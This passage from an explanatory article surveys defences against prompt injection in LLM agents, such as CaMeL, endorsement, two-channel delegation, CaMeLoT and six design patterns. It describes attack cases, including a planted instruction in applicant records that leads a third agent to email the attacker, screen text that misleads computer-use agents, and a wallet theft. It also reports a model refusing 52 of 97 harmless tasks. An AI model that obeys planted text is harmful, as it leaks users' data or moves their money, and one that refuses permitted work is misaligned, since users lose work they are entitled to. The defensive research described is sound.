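In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the plan alone stops the attack, because the attack requires a tool call or file that the plan would never include, such as a money transfer when the user had asked only for a summary of recent payments. The tags and policies matter in the other 47, where the plan already contains a step the attacker can use.

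An exception occurred when the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model then sometimes wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested. This let the attacker choose the action again, and two attacks succeeded that way with the policies off.

Planning in advance is also hard for the model because it has to write code for tool results it has never seen, while an ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its format (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The researchers therefore added descriptions of each tool's output. Even so, on a set of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

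Those tests ran without policies, so the smaller loss for strong models applies only to planning. Better models may still fail the tasks that policies block. In the banking tests, both models fell to 37.5%, and Garby and colleagues attribute the drop to restrictions so strict that they make many tasks impossible. For example, if the user wants to pay the account named in an invoice, a policy against taking the recipient from an untrusted file will block the payment whichever model writes the plan.

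### Work that builds on CaMeL

Garby and colleagues address this with endorsement, which lets the planning model mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable before reading any outside text. Their agent completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by changing a payment request in a file that the user had told the agent to follow. Without endorsement, the agent resisted this attack but completed fewer tasks.

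They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program starts by marking a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the removal never runs, so CaMeL does not tag the mark as private, and an email that depends on the mark can reveal the balance. An attacker who cannot influence the planning model would struggle to get such a program written, but the example shows why a claim of guaranteed security needs a formal proof. Garby and colleagues wrote a proof for their own system and checked it by computer.

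A more practical gap appears when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator included the summary in its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it planned both a message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

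The theft from Grok's wallet followed the same pattern, with Bankr in the place of the third agent.

The remedy is to give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the two channels. GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%) account for most of the 12.9% average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on it. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated AgentDojo with attacks, so a defence is not always the cause of low completion rates on this suite.

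Agents that operate a screen need a different adaptation, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes out in advance what to do in every situation it expects. Planted text can't add a new action to this plan, but it can deceive the model that reads the screen about which situation applies. The agent may therefore follow a legitimate branch of the plan to a malicious website.

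CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, so it may detect a forbidden step only after completing several others. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole planned program before any tool runs. It lists the possible paths through the program and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, the planning model gets an explanation and tries again. This avoids having to undo a half-finished task, but some checks must wait until the program runs because they depend on values that are unknown before then.

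### Six design patterns and what each forbids

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and accepting that these will do less. The paper describes six ways to follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

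| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not see the results of its actions, and may choose only from a fixed list | Get it to choose an unsuitable action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | Untrusted text may not add tool calls to the plan | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A document may not affect how the system reads other documents | Win a better result for their own document |
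| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted text | Make the other model return a false value |
| Code, then execute | The agent may not depart from a program written in advance | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's original words may not remain in the prompt when the model writes its answer | Influence the search or summary made from those words |

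CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern and adds tags and policies to control the data. The first pattern is the most secure and the least flexible. A customer-service agent could use it to offer a link to the last order or the password page, so planted text in the order would never reach the model. The sixth pattern is the only one aimed mainly at a dishonest user. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a request into a database search and then discard the request before writing a quote, so a demand for a huge discount would no longer be in the prompt.

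The paper works through ten applications but doesn't measure attack rates or completed tasks, so it supports its claims by reasoning about each design. That reasoning is strongest where ordinary software enforces the limit. A language model used as a check can still miss attacks, and the tests of Task Shield showed that the missed attacks may be mostly covert.

### Which harms these limits reach

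Limits work best against data exposure and unintended actions, because both require a step that software can block. Preventing an agent from sending data after it reads untrusted text stops the leak, and denying it permission to run commands stops it from installing a package. The limits on sending data must also cover less obvious channels, such as images, calendar events and page requests.

Whether an injection can bypass a policy depends on whether the software can check the rule. If the software had made the usual ownership check and the booking system had calculated the price, Tenable's customer could not have seen another person's card or changed the cost of a trip, whatever they convinced the model of.

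These limits help least against biased judgement, where the harm is in an ordinary output such as a score. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design for CV screening, a separate model scores each CV or copies its facts into fixed fields. This stops a candidate from making the model reject everyone who worked for a rival company, but the candidate can still raise their own score.

The same limit applies to a safety sheet with a missing hazard or a seller's text that shapes an assistant's advice. CaMeL could record that the advice came from an untrusted source, but it would record the same for honest advice based on a seller's page.

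### Why approval prompts become a habit

When software cannot determine whether an action is legitimate, it usually asks the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this for email, since a user who has just asked to send a message will probably be willing to review it. Reviewing is much harder through a voice assistant, and even a careful reader can miss data hidden in characters that the screen does not display. In their file-management example, the user would have to approve many commands that few non-experts would understand.

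They also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. They cite research on mental fatigue and a study of privacy notices on phones, and conclude that people may stop reading requests they find annoying. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its unsolved problems. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

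This evidence explains why people might approve actions by habit, but it doesn't establish how often they approve an injected one. Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring this. People in it noticed something wrong only 25% of the time, even when an alert interrupted them. But acknowledging a warning differs from approving a payment, and people may take more care with their own money.

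Frequent approval requests make the problem worse. An employee who approves 40 harmless actions a day will have approved 8,000 after 200 working days, none of which gave her a reason to expect a harmful one. With CaMeL's tags, a system could ask for approval only when untrusted text has influenced a sensitive part of the action, such as the recipient. The request could then show her that the address came from a stranger's email and which file is about to be sent there, giving her a specific reason to refuse.
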